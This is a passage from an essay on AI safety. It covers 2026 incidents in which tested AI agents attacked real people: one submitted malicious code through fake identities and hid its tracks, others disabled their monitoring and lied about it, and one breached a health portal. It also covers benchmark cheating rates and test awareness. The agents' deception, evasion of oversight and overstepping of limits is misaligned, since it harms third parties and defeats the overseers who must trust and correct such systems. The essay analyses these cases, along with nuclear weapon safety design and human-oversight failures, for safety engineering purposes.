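|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 increases its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%. Small tests exaggerate the jump further because they can miss rare successes. At an accuracy of 0.50 per step, the model succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, so a test with 100 attempts has a 91% chance of recording no successes.

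Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sharp rise in a score does not prove a sharp change in the model. But sometimes only the all-or-nothing score matters. A program with one fatal error in ten lines does not run, and a defender cares only whether an attack works. Someone who measured p, the chance of getting a single step right, could have predicted the rise, provided they knew which steps the task needed and had thought to test for it. They would also have to allow for models that correct their own mistakes, because the errors are then no longer independent.

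### What can be forecast

Pretraining loss is the most regular quantity developers have for forecasting. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' losses on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning, had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose only from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki, who wrote the post, says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

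Even pretraining loss began to fall faster than its earlier trend in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the independent evaluator METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Someone extrapolating the old trend would have expected a fall of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but at the new rate it takes less than eight months.

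OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to its long-running investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the steep part of the curve may reflect catching up rather than a new long-run rate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi passes on a concern that the graph may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. He also mentions, but doubts, a concern that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement.

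The loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which is also the stage where models can learn to cheat. A forecaster can therefore estimate roughly how well the next model will predict text and, with less confidence, how well it will do on benchmarks, but can say very little about which new things it will be able or inclined to do.

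### Agents that acted against real people

In July 2026 agents in an AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says their task was to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

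Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. It went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the test within about an hour. It found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

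Agents in different runs also affected one another. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI had not designed the test to connect the agents in this way.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search of its records, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A wider search of roughly 481 million found nothing else as severe, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the result is weak evidence of how often a connected agent misbehaves.

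Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In two later cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so.

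### Persistence, faulty rewards or something worse

OpenAI said the agents that weakened its monitoring might have been showing "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Over-persistence would mean that an agent is doing what its user asked but continues past the point where it should stop. This partly fits AISI's incident, in which the agents were trying to complete their task. Nobody had explicitly told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt had led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

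AISI's follow-up experiments are harder to explain as persistence alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned the model to the middle of the attack in a simulation and edited its summary of the work so far. With about four added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, it usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 such pieces, it still went on attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0–13% of the time.

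The model could often state the relevant fact and still fail to act on it. AISI suggests that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would be misgeneralisation, although AISI had no access to the training details and could not confirm this explanation.

When Mythos 5 gave reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, they were often bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than other, less capable Anthropic models, although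 more capable models should make fewer. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the bias is probably towards finishing the assigned task.

Faulty rewards would explain the bias. Reinforcement learning that rewards only finished tasks strengthens whatever reasoning came before success, even if the reasoning was unsound. In simulated training environments, the thought "none of this is real" would usually be true and would often precede a reward. A model could then keep relying on that thought in situations where it is false. This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, as AISI says of its own hypotheses about training.

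The published evidence from AISI's incident can be explained without supposing that a model had hidden aims of its own. Fake identities, concealed activity and a false denial are also what one would expect from a model that deceived people to pursue such aims, which is the worst reading. But the deception served the task that AISI had set, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The model's motive makes little difference to the maintainer it deceived.

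Future tests may not be able to distinguish between these readings, because newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model, in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models considered this far more often. The later models' better behaviour may reflect better training, or it may appear only when they suspect a test. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0%, but when it gave up on an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than harm, so it might behave worse where attacks are easier.

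### How far developers' choices govern cheating

Leading AI models cheat at very different rates, which suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of training capable models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

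The highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, which suggests that developers have a great deal of influence over how often their models cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats and is among the most capable models available, so a low rate does not require a weak model. Outsiders cannot tell which choices mattered, because developers differ in their training tasks, how carefully they write the scoring, the checks they run for cheating, and the size of their models, and they publish too little to separate the effects.

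The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%, and Grok was at 78%. In Gray Swan's tests, Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and OpenAI models took the first four places, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Grok does badly on both benchmarks and Opus 5.5 does well on both, which supports the idea that some models are generally more prone to cheating than others. But 0.8% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat on a particular job.

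Mazeika says that users, too, can sometimes keep cheating under control with instructions such as "Do your own work". But in the AISI replays, even an explicit instruction did not always stop Mythos 5.

Gray Swan says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is 98%.

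## How nuclear weapons were made safe against unforeseen accidents

A 0.8% chance of misbehaviour may be tolerable in a software agent, but not in a hydrogen bomb. During the Cold War the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons on aircraft, on missiles and in storage, exposed to fires, crashes and human error. Nobody could list every possible accident. After a decade of alarming accidents, engineers found a method that does not need such a list, but the armed services took much longer to adopt it.

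### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never explode otherwise. Weapon designers call this the always/never problem. The two requirements conflict because any switch that blocks an accidental signal can also stick and block a real one.

Suppose a switch wrongly closes in 1 accident out of 100 and wrongly stays open in 1 authorised use out of 1,000. If two such switches are wired one after the other and fail independently, both wrongly close in only 1 accident out of 10,000, but the weapon fails in about 2 authorised uses out of 1,000. If they are wired side by side, so that either can pass the signal, the weapon fails in only 1 authorised use out of a million, but the signal wrongly gets through in about 2 accidents out of 100.

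Until the late 1950s designers could largely avoid this conflict by keeping the nuclear material out of the bomb until shortly before use. In February 1950 the crew of a failing B-36 bomber dropped their weapon into the Pacific off British Columbia and bailed out. Early accidents like this one carried no risk of a nuclear explosion, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons.

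Sealed-pit weapons ended the safeguard of keeping the nuclear material separate from the rest of the weapon. They hold this material, called the pit, permanently inside the ordinary explosive that compresses it. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) lists the advantages: the material is better protected, the weapon needs much less maintenance, and crews can ready it sooner. But everything needed for a nuclear explosion was now in one case, and only switches and similar devices kept electrical energy away from the detonators.

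Officials were confident in those devices. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Both statements appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. It also includes a 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, which described safety as a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready for use. Carlson worried that people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war. Weaver cites another early study, which estimated that, with weapons loaded on aircraft, there was a one-in-five chance each decade of a hydrogen bomb going off by accident.

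### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The plane was on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell from the plane as it broke up.

Each bomb had a ready/safe switch, which a small motor turned when the crew sent it a 28-volt signal. Other devices were meant to delay the arming sequence until the bomb was on its way to a target. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled out the pins that kept the first bomb's power supply inactive. The parachute opened, and other components started up as they would have in a real attack. Three of the four safety mechanisms had been defeated, and only the ready/safe switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. Reports released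 later confirm this, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned the bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts inside the switch.

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He pointed out that bombers had sometimes flown with the switch already enabled, because of shorted wires or human error. He concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports.

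The four mechanisms gave less protection than their number suggested, although one could argue that the safety system passed its test because the switch worked. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same things as one that a crew releases on purpose, so a single event could defeat several mechanisms at once, as with the backup pumps that shared a maintenance crew.

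As with the Patriot's clock, engineers had already worked on a remedy. Stevens (2001), who led much of Sandia's safety work, writes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that the Air Force had not yet installed an available modification that would have improved the bombs' response to the accident. ("S2C" stands for safety, security and use control.) After Goldsboro, the Air Force took this type of bomb out of service until it had made the change.

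### The Walske criteria

More accidents followed. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire with five nuclear weapons on board. In 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and the ordinary explosive in two of its bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering radioactive material. A B-52 carrying four bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, and the US government cancelled airborne alert the next day. None of these accidents produced a nuclear explosion.

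Officials could not agree on how safe the weapons had to be. A typical requirement set the permitted chance of accidental detonation at one in a million, without specifying whether this was per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission. He recognized that if the figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one accidental detonation, which no politician could accept.

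Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set separate limits for ordinary service and for accidents. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by an expert panel, reproduces the wording. The limits apply to premature nuclear detonation caused by faulty components, before the weapon receives its pre-arming signal or, for a missile warhead, before launch. They assume that the weapon receives no input except specified signals, such as those used for monitoring:

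- In normal environments, the probability must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per accident or exposure.

A normal environment is one that a weapon must survive and still work reliably afterwards. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash, it may stop working but must stay safe. Under the limit for normal environments, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a detonation in normal service over its life. The limit for abnormal environments applies to the chance of a detonation once an accident has happened, so designers could not meet it by arguing that crashes were rare.

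A separate rule, one-point safety, covers accidental detonation of the ordinary explosive. To produce a full nuclear explosion, this explosive must go off at several points at almost the same instant so that it compresses the pit evenly. A crash or fire is more likely to set it off at one point. The rule requires that if detonation starts at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design itself must ensure this, without help from a removable safety device. *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) notes that some American designs had not been one-point safe.

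Neither rule limits the spread of plutonium, so a bomb could scatter it over farmland, as at Palomares, and still meet both. In 1990 the government had no numerical standard for this danger.

### The burned circuit boards

Walske expected his standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons. But in 1968 Sandia set up a safety department under Stevens, and its engineers soon concluded that nobody could show whether a weapon met the accident standard.

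The accident record was much too short to show that the odds of a nuclear explosion were as low as one in a million. Donnell counts 32 accidents in which the ordinary explosive burned or detonated or radioactive material escaped, and even a far longer record without a nuclear explosion would not have been enough. Tests could not establish the odds either, because they destroyed expensive hardware and each covered only one kind of accident. In an accident, a weapon might be crushed and burned in either order, with stray electricity at any stage.

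Contractors tried to calculate the probability of an accidental detonation. They drew fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to one, and gave each failure a probability. Some arrived at totals such as 1 in 10¹¹, although nobody had data to support the individual numbers. To see how hard a complete analysis would be, Stevens's group entered the wiring of an imaginary electric stove into a computer. The stove's switches were roughly as complicated as those of an early nuclear weapon, and it had too many possible paths to failure for anyone to examine them all.

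The engineers then tested how a weapon's parts behaved when burned or crushed. The plastic that insulated circuit boards charred and began to conduct electricity. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force a switch closed. Earlier designers had assumed instead that heat would melt soldered joints and break the circuits, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. A fault tree based on a circuit diagram would leave out the new connections a fire can create, because the diagram shows only those in an undamaged weapon.

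Stan Spray, who led the design work, showed the charred parts to visiting officials in what people called the "Burned-Board Briefing". The tests also revealed that, in a weapon that had just entered production, a strong current could char one of the circuit boards and create unintended connections. Sandia had production halted, had the few finished units recalled, and fitted fuses to limit the current.

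Spray's group stopped trying to predict everything a weapon might do in a fire. They looked for a few parts whose behaviour they could predict from well-understood physical properties, and arranged those parts so that the weapon's safety did not depend on the rest. They had the basic idea by mid-1969.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The method's formal aim, according to Donnell, is to keep energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts needed for a nuclear explosion until at least one of those parts has permanently stopped working. Three principles make this possible.

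Isolation means predictably separating these parts from energy that could operate them. The designers put the parts inside an exclusion region, surrounded by strong barriers that keep electricity out. A stray current elsewhere in the weapon then cannot operate them, whichever wires have melted together.

But a completely sealed region would also keep out a real firing signal, which would violate the "always" half of the problem. The designers therefore need an opening that an accident cannot operate. Under the principle of incompatibility, the opening responds only to energy or information that an accident will not duplicate. The old ready/safe switch failed this test because it responded to 28 volts of direct current, which many wires in an aircraft carry. Its replacement, the strong link, is a mechanical switch that lets the firing signal through only after it receives a long, specific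 pattern called the unique signal. Weaver explains that the weapon does not store this pattern, so a short circuit inside the weapon cannot release it. If the strong link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position.

A modern weapon typically has two strong links. One is operated by the unique signal, which shows that a person intends to use the weapon. The other responds to the motion of a real flight to the target. An accidental fall might imitate that motion, as it did at Goldsboro, but it should not produce the unique signal.

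No barrier or strong link can survive every fire, so the third principle, inoperability, requires the weapon to become incapable of a nuclear explosion before these protections fail. The designers choose a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and build this "weak link" from a material that fails at a fairly low temperature.

Suppose, using invented temperatures, that a weak link fails at 200°C and the barriers and strong links hold until 600°C. If a fuel fire heats the weapon to only 150°C, nothing fails, and the barriers keep stray electricity out of the exclusion region. If the weapon reaches 400°C, the weak link fails and permanently disables it while the barriers still hold. At 800°C the barriers fail too, and electricity may reach the exclusion region, but the weak link, which is needed for detonation, has already failed.

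Safety requires the weak link to fail before the isolation does. A weak link that fails at a lower temperature does not guarantee this order, because a fire might heat one side of the weapon first. The designers therefore put the strong and weak links close together, so that both heat up together. As long as the designers can ensure the order, they do not have to know when either failure will happen or how the fire started.

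This also eases the always/never problem. A weapon in a fire no longer has to work, so it can include a part that reliably ruins it there without failing any performance requirement. The "always" and "never" requirements still conflict in normal service, where the weak link must not fail and the strong links must open on command.

Accidents can crush a weapon as well as burn it, so designers can also add weak links that fail when the weapon is crushed. They also use several independent sets of safeguards and multiply their failure probabilities, as in the example of the pumps, to find the probability that all of them fail. Two sets that each fail in at most 1 accident in 1,000 would both fail in at most 1 in a million, which would just meet Walske's limit for accidents. Three such sets would all fail in at most 1 in a billion.

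The multiplication is the weakest part of the argument. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, says that Sandia asserts these figures because ordinary testing cannot prove them. Supporting even the 1-in-1,000 figure with 50% confidence would take about 700 tests without a failure, for one set of conditions. Sandia instead relies on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. To make shared failures less likely, it uses different materials, locations and design teams for the different safeguards. A separate department with its own funding and managers looks for weaknesses the designers missed. These are good reasons to think the risk is very low, but the one-in-a-million figure has not been measured.

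### Why the changes took decades

The armed services had resisted safety devices long before the burned boards. In the late 1950s Sandia wanted to add switches that would stop a missile warhead from arming until they sensed the motion of a launch, and the Army objected that another switch would make the weapon less reliable. Sandia's name for the devices, "goofproofers", did not help its case, and according to Stevens the Air Force replied that it had no "goof off" personnel.

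The reliability objection had a sound basis, since every extra switch can fail in wartime, and planners feared that weapons unlikely to work might not deter an enemy. There were also other objections. In February 1974 a Sandia engineer proposed fitting the new safeguards to older bombs. Two of the laboratory's vice presidents opposed him, partly because the proposal would suggest that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. They also preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

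That November another vice president, Glenn Fowler, put the warning in a letter to the government. He recommended retiring or modifying seven types of air-delivered weapon and replacing four others. Until this was done, he wanted the services to keep these weapons on high alert only where national security absolutely required it. Two senior officials, one a former Sandia manager, reacted angrily to the burned-board display, and the government ordered more studies. A review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could calculate how unsafe some of the weapons were. Senior officials decided that gradual improvement was acceptable because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, an inference that Stevens's engineers had rejected.

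The first weapon with the new safeguards, the B61-5 bomb, entered service in 1977. The older F-4 fighters that carried it for NATO could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted ground crews to send the signal as late as possible, but the Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when loading the bomb, so the planes stood on alert without that safeguard.

A presidential task group found it "distressing" that the government had identified technical improvements in 1973 but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. In 1990, only half the stockpile had the new safeguards. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney banned the short-range attack missile from bombers on peacetime alert that year, after Sandia's directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the problem.

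The same conflict slowed protection against plutonium dispersal. Designers could now use an insensitive explosive that was much less likely to go off in a crash. But it contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier for the same yield. In 1983 the designers of the W88 warhead for the Trident submarine missile chose the conventional explosive. The 1990 panel asked the government to reconsider that choice.

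### Coded locks against unauthorised use

Strong and weak links do little to stop a person who has the weapon and knows how to arm it. In 1960 the United States was stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, and members of Congress who visited the sites found American control of the weapons inadequate. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, remembered a coded switch that Sandia had recently shown him. The switch became the basis of the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons assigned to NATO.

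Some military studies had argued that guards and fences were enough. The services also insisted on the word "permissive" instead of Sandia's original "prescribed". Resentment lasted for years, and failing batteries in the early equipment made it worse.

Strong links and permissive action links (PALs) both wait for a particular signal, but they solve different problems. A strong link's unique signal distinguishes a deliberate act from an accident. It does not need to be secret, because it only has to be a signal that an accident such as a fire is very unlikely to generate. A PAL is meant to stop unauthorised people from using the weapon, so its code gives no protection once they know it.

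The permissive action link (PAL) and the safety switch should also be unlocked at different times. Commanders want to unlock the PAL soon after they receive authorisation, so that the weapon is ready. The safety switch should block the firing signal until as late as possible, after the crew has committed the weapon to its target. If one device did both jobs and was unlocked early, a bomber might fly for hours with neither protection. Sandia has therefore kept the two devices separate, with a different engineering team for each.

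### Applying the method to AI

Brewer suggests that the principles could help engineers of other high-consequence systems. For AI, isolation is the easiest principle to copy. Developers can keep an agent away from the internet, payment systems and industrial equipment, so that its mistakes cannot affect them. But the kind of barrier matters, because a configuration error gave Anthropic's models internet access they were not supposed to have. A computer with no network hardware would have stayed offline whatever its settings.

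Brewer's distinction between active and passive safety explains the difference. An active safeguard, such as an airbag, has to act at the right moment, whereas a passive one, such as a wall, is already in place. Most safeguards for AI agents are active. A monitor, for example, has to recognise bad behaviour and interrupt it in time.

Incompatibility would require a form of permission that nothing in ordinary work could be mistaken for. OpenAI's agents broke this rule when they treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. A developer could instead require a person to approve such changes with a physical key on a separate machine, since no text in the agent's instructions could replace the key. The key would help only if the agent had no other way to make the change, just as a strong link is useless if the barrier beside it has a hole.

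Inoperability is much harder to copy in AI, because a system would have to lose its ability to do harm before its restraints fail, whatever causes them to fail. A weapon designer can get this order of failure from a metal's melting point, but no known property of a neural network provides it. In *CoinRun* and the insecure-code experiments, the order was reversed, because the systems lost the intended goals but kept their skills.

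Developers can build partial substitutes outside the model. They might give an agent passwords that expire every hour unless a person renews them, so it loses access even if nobody notices a problem. But the expiry system is itself software, and an hour may be long enough to do damage. The agent might also create new accounts before its passwords expire, or use accounts left behind by other agents, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

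Sandia's demand for predictability is also hard to meet with AI models. Brewer says that engineers must be able to identify the critical properties of a safety feature, analyse and test them, reproduce them in manufacturing, and verify them in the finished product. They can do all this for a metal that melts at a known temperature. Developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests can test its refusals, but they cannot identify everything inside the model that produces them or show that the model will still refuse in new conditions. A second model used as a filter may not be an independent layer of protection, because two models trained on similar data may miss the same things.

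The analogy also fails when a person or an AI agent searches for a way past a barrier, which a fire does not do. A person misusing an AI model may rephrase a request hundreds of times, and an agent pursuing a task may look for a route around an obstacle. This is closer to the problem PALs address, and a PAL depends on secrecy and tamper resistance as well as physics.

The method should work best where an AI system acts through a physical device. If software controls the heater in a chemical plant, engineers can fit a fuse that melts and cuts the power when the heater gets too hot, whatever the software does. They have no such fuse for a general-purpose model that writes code or gives advice, because its harmful answers come through the same channel as its useful ones.

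## Whether people can stay in control when events move fast

Where engineers cannot build in an automatic safeguard, organisations usually rely on a "human in the loop", someone who must approve an automated system's action before it takes effect. An approval step is easy to add, but it helps only if the operator would notice a bad decision and could stop it.

### What the approver needs

To stay in control, a person who approves a machine's actions must see the relevant facts, know enough to judge them, have time to do so, and be free to refuse. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, had to confirm treatments without seeing enough of the facts or knowing enough to judge them. The machine kept halting with poorly explained error messages, and operators got used to pressing P for "proceed", sometimes dozens of times a day, according to Military Times' *The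 military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026). Six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died.

In one of these accidents, in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The console indicated that the patient had received only a small part of his dose, when he had received far too much. The operator pressed P, and the machine fired again. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not hear or see him. She had the time and freedom to stop, but nothing on the console gave her a reason to.

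Military Times calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "not a safeguard but a design failure". People pay less attention when they have almost nothing to do, and they lose skills they don't practise. The criticism is too harsh for an approver who does related work all day and has separate sources of information, but it fits many monitoring jobs. Automation can also make the remaining work harder. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cites aerospace research in which operators' workload rose and they understood the situation less well. They had to work out what the system was doing before they could intervene.

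The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over without warning in 2009, when ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* describes how the junior pilot, now flying by hand, pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

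Approvers can also run out of time when they have too many decisions to make. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that people who must approve a thousand recommended targets in a day are rubber-stamping them. In an eight-hour shift, they would have about 29 seconds for each target. Approvers who are formally free to refuse may also have little real freedom to do so if they must justify every refusal but never an approval.

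### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. People may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to report, and how often they follow its wrong advice. Students did a simple flight simulation that required them to respond to changes on a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced when a response was necessary. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the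 aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

People also often defer to AI chatbots. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes an experiment at the Wharton business school in which people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time and became more confident even when it misled them. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a wrong answer. Someone who would otherwise catch half of the errors would then catch only about a quarter.

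One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, but this takes up time that the machine was often bought to save.

### Three nuclear false alarms

Missile warnings are hard to judge because officers have only minutes to identify a false alarm. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a submarine may take much less.

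On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Someone had loaded a training scenario into a computer connected to the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. But NORAD's officers could also check the satellites and radars directly, and these had detected nothing, so within about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack. NORAD later built a separate test facility to keep training scenarios out of the live system.

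On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed missiles coming from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing in no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. Officers again checked the sensors, found nothing and called off the alert within minutes. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later, before engineers traced it to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent out messages reporting zero missiles to test its communication lines, and the faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

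The third case depended more on one man's judgement. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided within about five minutes that the warning was false. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the system, which was new. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says he did not report the alert to his superiors, but Petrov said he phoned them and told them it was a malfunction. Proof came more than a quarter of an hour later, when no missiles arrived. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

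In the two American cases, officers had information that did not pass through the faulty computer. Petrov had none in time, because ground radars could not yet have detected missiles below the horizon. He later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. His reasoning was sensible, but a real attack could have begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders. Another officer with the same screen might have reported an attack. Disaster was avoided that night because of who was on duty, which is much weaker protection than a second set of sensors.

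### Sagan's study of nuclear command

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used the history of American nuclear command to test Charles Perrow's normal accident theory against high-reliability theory. Sagan chose a hard case for Perrow's theory. No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, and the armed forces had ample money and strong reasons to prevent such an accident.

Several of the close calls he found happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stopped them.

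Three days later, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Officers learned that the warning was false when nothing exploded. The 1979 alarm, seventeen years later, was very similar.

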